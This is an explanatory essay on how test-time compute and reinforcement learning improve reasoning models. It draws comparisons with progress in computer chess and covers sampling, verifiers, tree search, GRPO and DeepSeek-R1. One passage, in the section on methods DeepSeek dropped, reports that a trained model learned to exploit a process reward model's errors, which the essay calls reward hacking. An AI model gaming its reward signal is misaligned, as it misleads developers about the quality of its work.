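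They argue that the relationship is causal because engineers had tested the effect of more computation directly. Deep Blue's team, for example, planned its hardware on the assumption that ten times the speed was worth 200 points. But even that figure lowers the estimate of computing power's contribution. Computing power in the data grew by about 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which at 200 points per order of magnitude is 28 points a year, or about three quarters of the 37.6 points that programs gained. The paper also gives the total growth in chess computing power as a factor of 100 million in one place and 140 in another, without explaining the difference.

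The Go results are another reason not to read the percentage as a share of credit. Ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points, almost the same as in chess, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation in strength because Go programs with similar amounts of compute differed more.

The chess estimates disagree less than their percentages suggest, because they cover different years and count different things as hardware. Computing power accounts for a larger share of the progress over a long period that starts with the slow machines of the 1950s. Software accounts for a larger share of Stockfish's progress between 2013 and 2021, because processors improved only eightfold and each doubling of computing power added less playing strength than before. The claim that compute explains most of the progress in chess means little without a starting year, a machine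 and a rule for crediting software that makes better use of the machine.

### Knowledge returns in learned form

Shannon considered a program that would adjust its own evaluation function based on the results of its games, but he thought the available methods impractical. DeepMind's AlphaZero put the idea into practice in 2017. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes how AlphaZero trained a neural network on millions of games against itself. During each game it used Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the lines the network rates as promising.

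AlphaZero is a type B program that learns how to select which moves to search, something Shannon and Botvinnik tried to specify by hand. Thompson and colleagues describe it as unusual among chess programs for putting more effort into evaluating positions than into searching deeply. The selective approach worked once researchers had a way to learn which moves to search and enough computation to do so.

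Stockfish's developers reached a similar mixture by a different route, keeping alpha-beta search but adding a neural network, known as NNUE, to judge positions. Stockfish 17 was the strongest engine in 2025, according to the same paper. Learned knowledge thus replaced the hand-written kind in Deep Blue's evaluation function, as Sutton would expect. But chess knowledge did not become less important, and adding it to a program that already searched very well made the program stronger.

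Learned knowledge can even replace search during play. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the value of each legal move. It plays the move with the highest predicted value, without explicitly looking ahead. Against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast games), which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. That rating is not comparable with the engine ratings above because it comes from a different pool of players and a different speed of play.

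Search played a large part in producing this network. The training data came from 10 million games, and Stockfish 16, an engine that searches, labelled it by scoring every legal move in every position. This produced 15 billion labels and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor, or about a twentieth of a second per label. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as "distilling a search-based algorithm" into a network. Ruoss and colleagues moved the search from play to the preparation of training data, where it was done once instead of at every move.

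Much the same is true of a network trained through self-play. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's approach. With search turned off, BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100. A 2,100 rating is well below grandmaster strength, so the games alone do not establish that BT4 plays at grandmaster level. But BT4 also learned from games in which Leela was searching, and in both cases measuring only test-time compute would miss most of the search behind each move.

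The method of distillation also matters. Ruoss and colleagues had trained their network to assign each move's value to one of a set of ranges. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same Stockfish labels but spread the target over neighbouring ranges, so that small errors were penalised less than large ones. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the original 270-million-weight network had beaten AlphaZero playing without search. The new target closed the gap to AlphaZero with 400 search simulations per move. At least on puzzles, which have a known solution, a better training target made up for a substantial amount of search.

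This makes the old debate's distinction between knowledge and search less sharp. Search can produce knowledge, a network can store it, and a program can then produce better knowledge by searching with the network's help. If reasoning training works similarly, a language model could later use a shorter chain of thought to reach some of the results it first found by long trial and error. Anyone who compared only the compute used per answer would then credit the model with an ability that came from earlier search.

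### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

Chess offers unusually good conditions for estimating what caused progress. Anyone can run Stockfish 3 on a modern computer, but testing an old language-model training method with today's compute would require a new training run, which could be very expensive. Elo ratings also have no maximum, unlike benchmark scores, so researchers can compare chess programs across six decades. If the credit for progress is still disputed even in chess, a precise division of credit for language models deserves more suspicion.

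The larger difference is that chess has sharply defined moves and a definite goal, which is why Shannon chose it. A chess program can compute exactly which position follows from each move, so searching ten moves ahead introduces no errors about the rules. A language model that reasons through ten steps of a legal argument or a medical diagnosis can make a mistake at any step, and all the later steps may depend on it.

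The outcome of a chess game is also certain and takes almost no computation to determine. AlphaZero could therefore play millions of games and learn from every result without a person to judge them. Most questions that people ask a language model have no such automatic check. Formal proofs and programs with thorough tests come closest to chess in this respect.

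## How do repeated sampling and tree search turn computation into correct answers?

A language model that picks its tokens partly at random gives different answers to the same question, so a system can search by running it many times. Hariri and colleagues class this sampling of whole answers as one of three families of test-time methods, alongside searching over partial answers and extending a single chain of thought. In each family, extra computation helps up to a point, but it stops helping for different reasons.

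### Sampling whole answers

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has probability p = 0.02 of being correct, the chance that at least one of k = 100 attempts is correct is about 87%. If p is 0.0002, reaching about the same chance takes 10,000 attempts. If p is zero, no number of attempts helps.

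For a whole benchmark, pass@k is the average over its problems, also known as coverage. Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a finite set of attempts. They generate N attempts, count the C correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the N include at least one of those:

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 120 ways to draw three of the 10. All three are wrong in 56 of those draws, so pass@3 is 53%.

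In *Large Language Monkeys*, published shortly before o1 appeared, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, grows with the number of attempts. They sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from GitHub code repositories, they stopped at 250 to limit the cost. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The comparison favours sampling, because only one of the 250 attempts had to pass the tests.

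Sampling could also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o, using the same supporting software, solved 24% for $39.

High coverage does not always mean that a model can reason its way to the answer. The tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. MATH checks only the final answer, and when that answer is a small number, many wrong lines of reasoning can lead to it. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but those solutions came from a much stronger model working on grade-school problems. The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions, since ten random guesses among four options have a 94% chance of including the right one. The same caution applies when researchers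 use pass@k to compare base models with reasoning models.

### Choosing the right attempt

A user usually wants one answer, so the system must choose one from its samples. In best-of-n, a verifier scores n complete answers and the system submits the highest-scoring one. In majority voting, the system submits the most common final answer.

Voting needs no verifier, but the right answer has to be more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 30% of the time and scatters its errors over dozens of answers, the right answer will almost always win the vote. If the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, extra votes make that answer more certain to win. In the example with p = 0.02, about two of the 100 attempts are correct, so voting will usually pick a wrong answer.

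A verifier must be very accurate to pick out rare correct answers. Suppose 2% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts about two correct answers and five wrong ones, so a random choice among them is right less than a third of the time. With 1,000 attempts, it accepts about 20 correct answers and 49 wrong ones. Coverage is now almost 100%, but accuracy is still below a third because the number of accepted wrong answers grows in proportion to the number of correct ones.

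Brown and colleagues found this kind of plateau on MATH. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried choosing among the answers by voting, with a reward model (a network trained to score answers), and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

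Tests and proof checkers avoid most of this loss, but software tests can contain errors. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code. In the programming-contest set, 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

In August 2026, selection still missed correct answers among the sampled responses. Hariri and colleagues generated 80 responses per question for 186 recent competition problems, using Qwen3.6 and three effort settings of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. Qwen3.6 then scored every response without seeing the correct answer, and the system submitted the highest-scoring one.

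| Model | At least one of 80 correct | Selected answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| gpt-oss, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| gpt-oss, high effort | 93.6% | 81.7% |

The gaps of 8 to 16 points are much smaller than the 57-point gap in 2024. The models, problems and numbers of attempts all differ, so this is only weak evidence that verifiers have improved.

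With a poor scoring rule, extra attempts can lower accuracy. In a second experiment, on 120 competition problems, Hariri and colleagues selected the response whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model. For the strongest model, accuracy fell from 75.6% with one response to 65.8% with 80, even though at least one of the 80 was correct on 91.7% of the problems. Voting on the same responses reached 78.3%, a gain of 2.7 percentage points over a single response. Choosing a correct response whenever one existed would have gained 16.1 points.

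### Searching over unfinished answers

Sampling whole answers wastes computation when an attempt goes wrong in its second line and continues for another twenty. Beam search instead scores partial answers. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran beam search with a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. They trained the verifier on estimates of how likely each step was to lead to the right answer, which they obtained by having the language model finish partial solutions repeatedly.

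With a beam of 16 candidates and four continuations for each survivor, the procedure is:

1. Sample 16 possible first steps.
2. Score each one and keep the best four.
3. Sample four possible next steps from each survivor, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.
5. Add up the scores of the solutions that share a final answer, and submit the answer with the highest total.

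Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on MATH, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. Beam search did clearly better on small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget rose towards 256 samples, and it often did worse than best-of-n. It helped on fairly hard problems but lost accuracy on easy ones as the budget grew. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of problems.

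The likely cause is that a stronger search also finds solutions the scorer overrates. Some of the winning solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues also tried a version that continues each candidate a few steps further before scoring it. Looking ahead should make the scores more accurate, but this version generally did worst at equal budgets.

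Discarding candidates is also riskier in beam search than in alpha-beta pruning, which never changes the move a chess program chooses. If beam search drops every partial solution that could have led to the right answer, continuing the search will not recover it.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero used, doesn't discard a branch permanently. It builds a tree of partial solutions by repeating four operations:

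- **Select:** starting from the question, follow the most promising branch at each fork until reaching a partial solution that still has untried continuations.
- **Expand:** add a new step there.
- **Evaluate:** estimate the value of the new partial solution, either with a learned scorer or by completing it and checking the result.
- **Back up:** update the average score and visit count of every step on the path.

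A common rule for the selection step gives each option a the value

Q(a) + c · √(ln n / n(a))

Here Q(a) is the option's average score so far, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, n is the total number of tries at that fork, and c sets how strongly the search favours options it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 0.5, option A has averaged 0.6 over eight tries, and option B has averaged 0.4 over two. A's value is 0.87 and B's is 0.94, so the search tries B. If that attempt scores zero, B's value drops to 0.71 and the search goes back to A.

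A step in written reasoning can be almost any sentence, and its score often comes from another network that can make mistakes, whereas chess has fixed moves and certain outcomes. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing its R1 reasoning model and could not make it work at scale.

Because the best method varied with difficulty, Snell and colleagues also had the system choose its search settings based on each problem's difficulty. This nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation, 16 samples instead of 64. But they used 2,048 samples per problem to sort the problems by difficulty and didn't count those samples in the comparison. The saving therefore shows what a system could gain if it could judge difficulty with little computation.

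### Extending a single chain

In the third family of methods, a model keeps working on one answer. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its previous attempts, and its accuracy rose with each revision on average. But revision also turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so this approach also requires selecting an answer, which they did by voting or with a verifier.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, forced three small reasoning models to continue past the point where they would have stopped. They did this by replacing each end-of-thinking marker with the word "Wait". In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. The same rise and fall appeared for all three models on three sets of maths problems.

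Longer thinking can help or hurt accuracy, and one proposed explanation is that it makes the model's answers more varied. Some extra variety helps a model that is stuck on a wrong answer, but too much scatters its answers away from the right one. Splitting the same number of tokens among several shorter chains and taking a vote raised accuracy by up to 22%.

This is good evidence against inserting "Wait" repeatedly, but weaker evidence against long reasoning in general. The models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on the larger model's outputs. Forcing such a model to continue past its natural stopping point is different from training a model to use a longer chain well.

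Studies that let the model decide how long to reason also find diminishing returns. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 open models on five benchmarks. Accuracy rose with computation per answer and then flattened, sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. In 97% of cases, models spent more computation on their wrong answers than on their right ones. Hard problems take longer and models get them wrong more often, so this result does not show that longer reasoning causes errors.

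Token counts are also a poor way to compare models. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

### Exchanging training compute for test-time compute

If thinking longer can make up for a smaller model, a developer has to decide where to use a fixed amount of computation. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found that AlphaZero-style programs with less training could match better-trained ones at the board game Hex by searching more during play, and that the extra search they needed followed a simple relationship. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyses data from this work in which every program searched 64 positions per move during training and only the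 number searched during test games varied, so differences in strength along the resulting curve come entirely from test-time search.

Jones had expected search at test time to require much less compute than training, and was surprised at how easily one kind of compute replaced the other. Jones suggests this is because search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the program's play in all the positions that might arise.

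Snell and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models. They gave a small model extra test-time compute and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once, keeping the total computation for training and answering equal. The smaller model often did better on easy and intermediate questions, but on the hardest questions, training the larger model was the better use of computation.

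The result also depended on how many questions the model would have to answer. A larger model takes more compute to train and to run. With few questions, the training compute saved by choosing the smaller model allows a lot of extra computation on each one. When there are many, the saving per question is small, and the larger model does better on hard questions.

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, September 2026) helps explain why hard problems favour larger models. The study gave five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models simple tasks of adjustable length, such as adding a list of numbers. The probability of success fell roughly exponentially with the list's length n, in proportion to e^(−n/ν). Here ν, which measures how long a list the model can handle, was about 26 for the smallest model (1.5 billion weights) and 364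 for the largest (70 billion). Doubling a model's size raised ν by a factor of about 1.6.

The exponential part of this fit alone implies that the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time, so 100 attempts would give it a roughly 90% chance of at least one correct answer. With 300 numbers, its success rate would be about 1 in 86,000, and it would need nearly 200,000 attempts for the same chance. The largest model would add 300 numbers correctly about 44% of the time in a single attempt. Repeated sampling can thus replace a larger model with little computation on short problems, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with problem length.

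Larger models solved the tasks more reliably, but not in noticeably fewer tokens. The experiments cover one family of models on artificial tasks, and the rate of decline may be quite different for problems where a model can check its work along the way.

### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis shows

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart on which accuracy rose in a nearly straight line as test-time compute increased. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that many readers misunderstood charts of this kind. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that each further point of accuracy takes more compute than the last, and the total needed grows exponentially.

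Brute-force methods typically need exponentially more compute to keep improving. Ord points out that the curves in *Large Language Monkeys*, which come from repeatedly running an unchanged model, are also nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. The shape of o1's line therefore can't show that its method is better than repeated sampling.

The formula for pass@k explains why repeated sampling gives this shape. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it usually solves it after about 1/p attempts. Suppose a benchmark's problems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from p = 1 in 10 to p = 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then solves about another third of the problems, so coverage plotted against the logarithm of attempts follows an almost straight line until the problems run out. The line reflects the mix of easy and hard problems and doesn't require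 the model to improve from one attempt to the next.

Balachandran and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. With a perfect verifier, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, up to 256. On easy route-planning problems its accuracy went from 42% to 95%, but on hard ones it barely improved.

Ord still guesses that o1 does better than brute force, and OpenAI's chart gives some reason to agree. The lines in *Large Language Monkeys* show coverage, which on mathematics problems assumes a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer. When Brown and colleagues chose answers without one, accuracy levelled off at around 100 attempts. OpenAI's chart showed o1's accuracy, so if the model chose its answers without outside help, it had partly overcome the selection problem that limited plain sampling. This inference depends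 on the chart measuring accuracy, since a straight line alone would not support it.

Ord argues that a new method would show substantial progress if it levelled off at a higher score, for example at 80% where earlier methods stopped at 40%, or if its score rose more steeply with computation, as happens when a chess program adds alpha-beta pruning. Reducing computation by a constant factor only shifts the curve of score against computation to the left, which Ord considers useful but less impressive. Brown and colleagues found roughly this kind of shift between smaller and larger models of the same family. Ord may undervalue it, though, because a thousandfold reduction would allow results that would otherwise take too much computation.

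Either change is visible only if the old and new methods run on overlapping compute budgets. The first published ARC-AGI results for o1 and o3 did not overlap, and OpenAI's o1 chart had no numbers on its compute axis. A fair comparison of slopes uses the same range of scores, because a curve that levels off at both ends is steepest near the middle. Ord asks laboratories to plot brute-force sampling and human performance alongside their own models. The sampling line would have to use a verifier that is available when the model answers, because picking answers with the answer key would make brute force look better than it is.

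## What does reinforcement learning on long chains of thought change?

Repeated sampling leaves the model unchanged and looks for a correct answer among its attempts. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of sampling to change the model, so that later attempts are more likely to be correct. OpenAI gave few details of how it trained o1, but DeepSeek published much more about R1-Zero and R1, the reasoning models it released in January 2025.

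### The training loop

DeepSeek trained both models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round of training works like this:

1. The current model writes several answers to the same question.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage.
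4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

For an answer with reward r, the advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts are correct. If only 1 of 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87. If 15 of 16 are correct, each gets only +0.26, and the one wrong attempt gets −3.87.

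If all the attempts in a group are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO that leaves such groups out. Training therefore needs questions that the model already solves some of the time. A group of 16 attempts contains at least one correct answer about 15% of the time if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, but only about once in 600 groups if the chance is 0.01%.

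Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in mistaken or irrelevant steps, so a single attempt gives no information about which steps helped. But if the model is correct more often when it checks its arithmetic, training over many attempts will make checking more common without anyone rewarding it directly.

GRPO also limits how far one update can change the model and penalises drifting too far from a reference copy. Both ideas come from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The main difference is that PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that this prediction is especially hard with long chains of thought, because the model may later reverse what it wrote earlier.

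GRPO uses much less memory and computation than PPO, but it doesn't seem to be what makes reasoning training possible. In DeepSeek's comparison on the MATH benchmark, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after tuning it did nearly as well.

### What DeepSeek's models gained

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on solutions written by people. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then an answer. It gave one reward for an answer that passed an automatic check and another for keeping to that format. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million answers.

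R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. R1, which went through several further stages of training, scored 79.8%. Comparing these results with the starting score exaggerates the benefit over earlier methods, because DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model developed from the same base, scored 39.2%. The gain doesn't seem to come mainly from leaked test questions, since R1 also solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training.

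R1-Zero's answers became longer throughout training, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens. At one point the model also began to use "wait" much more often when it went back over its work. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Some of the improvement therefore came when the model was allowed more test-time compute, although DeepSeek attributes the growth in length entirely to the model's own adaptation.

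Results on a set of 2024 competition problems suggest that R1 used its tokens in a way that independent short answers could not match. R1 solved 61.8% of the problems with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, using fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. A majority vote over 16 of its answers barely helped, although together they used more tokens than R1 did. The comparison would be more convincing if both models had the same base, and voting is a weak way to use extra samples.

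R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of this reasoning in a more conversational style, used a language model to produce more such examples, and trained on several thousand of them before further reinforcement learning. At first this lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. The final R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%), but it was much better at competitive programming and at following instructions. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, R1-Zero did not need human demonstrations of reasoning beyond whatever its base model had absorbed in pre-training.

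DeepSeek acknowledges that the pre-training data for R1-Zero's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it repeated the reinforcement learning experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version conventionally trained to follow instructions. The training loop can therefore improve a model that was not trained on a reasoning model's output, although the result is far below R1-Zero's.

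### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods. One used a process reward model, the kind of step-by-step scorer that guides beam search, to give more feedback than a single check at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems with this method. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to produce in bulk. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the scorer's errors, which is called reward hacking, and retraining the scorer takes more compute. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra compute.

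The other method was Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek prompted the model to mark off its reasoning steps, searched over those steps with the help of a value model (a network that estimates how promising a partial answer is), and trained both models on the solutions it found. It planned to repeat this so that each round of search would produce better models for the next. But there were far more possible continuations than in chess, and when DeepSeek limited how many the search could try at each point, the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well, so DeepSeek could not reproduce the repeated improvement that AlphaZero had achieved.

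Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the same month, also used no tree search or process reward models. *LoongRL* (2025) cites both teams for using rule-based checks to limit reward hacking.

The design of R1-Zero's training supports the view that the simpler and more general method won. Tree search needs someone to decide what a step is, how many branches to try and how to score them. For R1-Zero, people specified only the problem, the format and the check on the answer, which is close to what Sutton recommends.

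The evidence against tree search is much weaker than the evidence for the simple loop. DeepSeek tested one way of dividing text into steps, with one kind of value model, and did not publish how far the attempt fell short or how much compute it used. It says that its failures do not mean these approaches cannot work, and it found that tree search can improve answers at test time when a good value model is already available. Computer chess is another reason to be cautious about ruling out tree search, since selective search failed there for years before AlphaZero made it work. Some researchers have since returned to using trees in training. One example is TreeRPO, a 2025 method that *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) cites among the variants of GRPO.

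### Why writing steps down is more than a larger budget

A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence in one pass. When the model writes a token and then reads it back, it can carry an intermediate result into another pass through the stack. A hypothetical model with 60 layers that writes 8,793 tokens could run up to about 530,000 layers in sequence.

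Suppose a model must work out the final order of five cups from a list of instructions for rearranging them. With a chain of thought, it can apply the instructions one at a time and write down the order after each. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that without these intermediate steps, no fixed number of layers is enough to solve the problem for lists of every length.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it may write before answering an input of length n.

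| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most, problems solvable with an amount of memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can compute, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can solve the cup problem. A chain of logarithmic length helps only a little at best, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem on which one would help. According to these results, the length of the chain matters as much as having one at all.

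The positive results hold for an idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each attention head, a part of the network that draws information from earlier tokens, spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest. They also modify how the network rescales its internal values and let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. The claim that transformers without a chain of thought cannot simulate every finite-state machine depends on the standard but unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

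*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion under different assumptions. It keeps numerical precision fixed, which is closer to practice, but lets the vector representing each token grow with the logarithm of the input length. Without a chain of thought, a fixed-depth transformer with this precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰. With T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and that a chain of unlimited length lets them simulate any computer program.

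If the conjectures are true, parallel sampling cannot replace a chain of thought on some problems. Sampling a thousand direct answers takes about a thousand times the compute of one, but each answer is still computed in the same small number of sequential steps, and voting among them adds few more. In terms of the counterfactual test, using more compute the old way would not be enough to solve these problems.

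The theorems have limited relevance to benchmarks because they concern inputs of unlimited length, while benchmark questions are finite. For any given length, a deep enough network could find the answer without a chain of thought, so a larger pre-trained model remains a possible substitute. The theorems also don't show that AIME problems need this much sequential computation. R1 might do better on them mostly because it can try several approaches and check the results.

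The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by training small transformers on four artificial tasks, including rearrangements like the cup problem and repeated squaring. On the three they expected to need sequential work, models with a chain of thought succeeded with only a few layers, while models without one needed many layers or failed. But these models trained on large amounts of synthetic data made for the tasks, whereas R1-Zero had to find useful chains through trial and error. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies what training can provably learn.

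*DeepSeek-R1* reports that, in early experiments, reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight model and a 16-billion-weight model made their answers longer but did not meaningfully improve their results on AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew and failed to make use of the room for more sequential computation.

### Old ingredients

The theoretical case for chains of thought is also little reason to credit o1 or R1, because language models were writing out their reasoning well before either. Researchers showed in 2022 that a few worked examples in the prompt, or just the instruction "Let's think step by step", made models reason in writing and improved their answers. Prompting had already made longer sequential computation available, and reinforcement learning then made the chains much longer and more useful.

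The other ingredients are also older than o1. Policy gradient methods, which make a network's outputs more or less probable according to the reward they receive, go back at least to a 1992 paper that *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) cites. PPO dates from 2017.

*STaR* (2022) came closest to the full recipe. It prompted a model to solve problems step by step and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. When the model failed, *STaR* gave it the correct answer as a hint and prompted it for reasoning that led there. It then trained the model on both sets of solutions and repeated the process. The starting model had to perform better than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak to improve this way even on arithmetic. DeepSeek met a similar obstacle with its small models more than two years later.

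Shao and colleagues treat self-training on correct answers as a simplified form of reinforcement learning, and describe both it and GRPO with the same general formula. In the example with 2 correct attempts out of 8, self-training would make the two correct answers more probable and discard the other six. GRPO also makes the six wrong answers less probable, and gives more weight to correct answers on questions the model usually gets wrong.

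GRPO was nearly a year old when R1 appeared, and its first results were modest. In *DeepSeekMath* it raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. Those experiments limited answers to 1,024 tokens and took their rewards from a trained scoring model. R1-Zero used nearly the same algorithm, but it started from a base model with 671 billion weights, allowed answers up to 32 and later 64 times as long, and took its rewards from automatic checks. Because all of these changed together, we can't tell from the two papers how much each contributed.

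The scale was new, but so was the discovery that this kind of training works so well. DeepSeek comes close to saying that only the scale was new when it names the keys to better reasoning as "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources", none of which is an algorithm. But the ingredients had been available since 2022, and it wasn't obvious that they would work so well together. Someone who tried the loop on a small model with a low limit on length would have had good reason to give up. DeepSeek also had to find out that it could leave out human demonstrations, process reward models and tree search, all of which had seemed promising. By then it knew from o1 that long reasoning could improve results, so some of the credit for the discovery belongs to OpenAI.

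Combining known parts at scale can reasonably count as an invention when nobody could have predicted the result from the parts. Reasoning training meets that standard, though its developers discovered the conditions under which an old learning algorithm works more than they discovered a new algorithm. Whether it gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable is a separate question. Running STaR's procedure on DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero's problems, length limits and compute would test more directly how much the newer algorithm matters. If the scores were close to R1-Zero's, the invention would be almost entirely the scale and the choice of problems.

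## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw out those the base model had?

R1-Zero's gains in mathematics have two possible explanations. Training may have made the model more likely to write solutions that its base model could already find in repeated attempts. Reinforcement learning would then move some of the search from use to training, because the developer runs many attempts during training and users need fewer afterwards. Alternatively, training may have enabled the model to solve problems that the base model would practically never have solved. Taking more samples from the base model would then be no substitute for the training, which favours calling it a new method under the counterfactual test.

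The difference between adding an ability and drawing one out is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even sampling tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Researchers therefore ask what a base model can solve within a feasible number of attempts, usually between 128 and 1,024.

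### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

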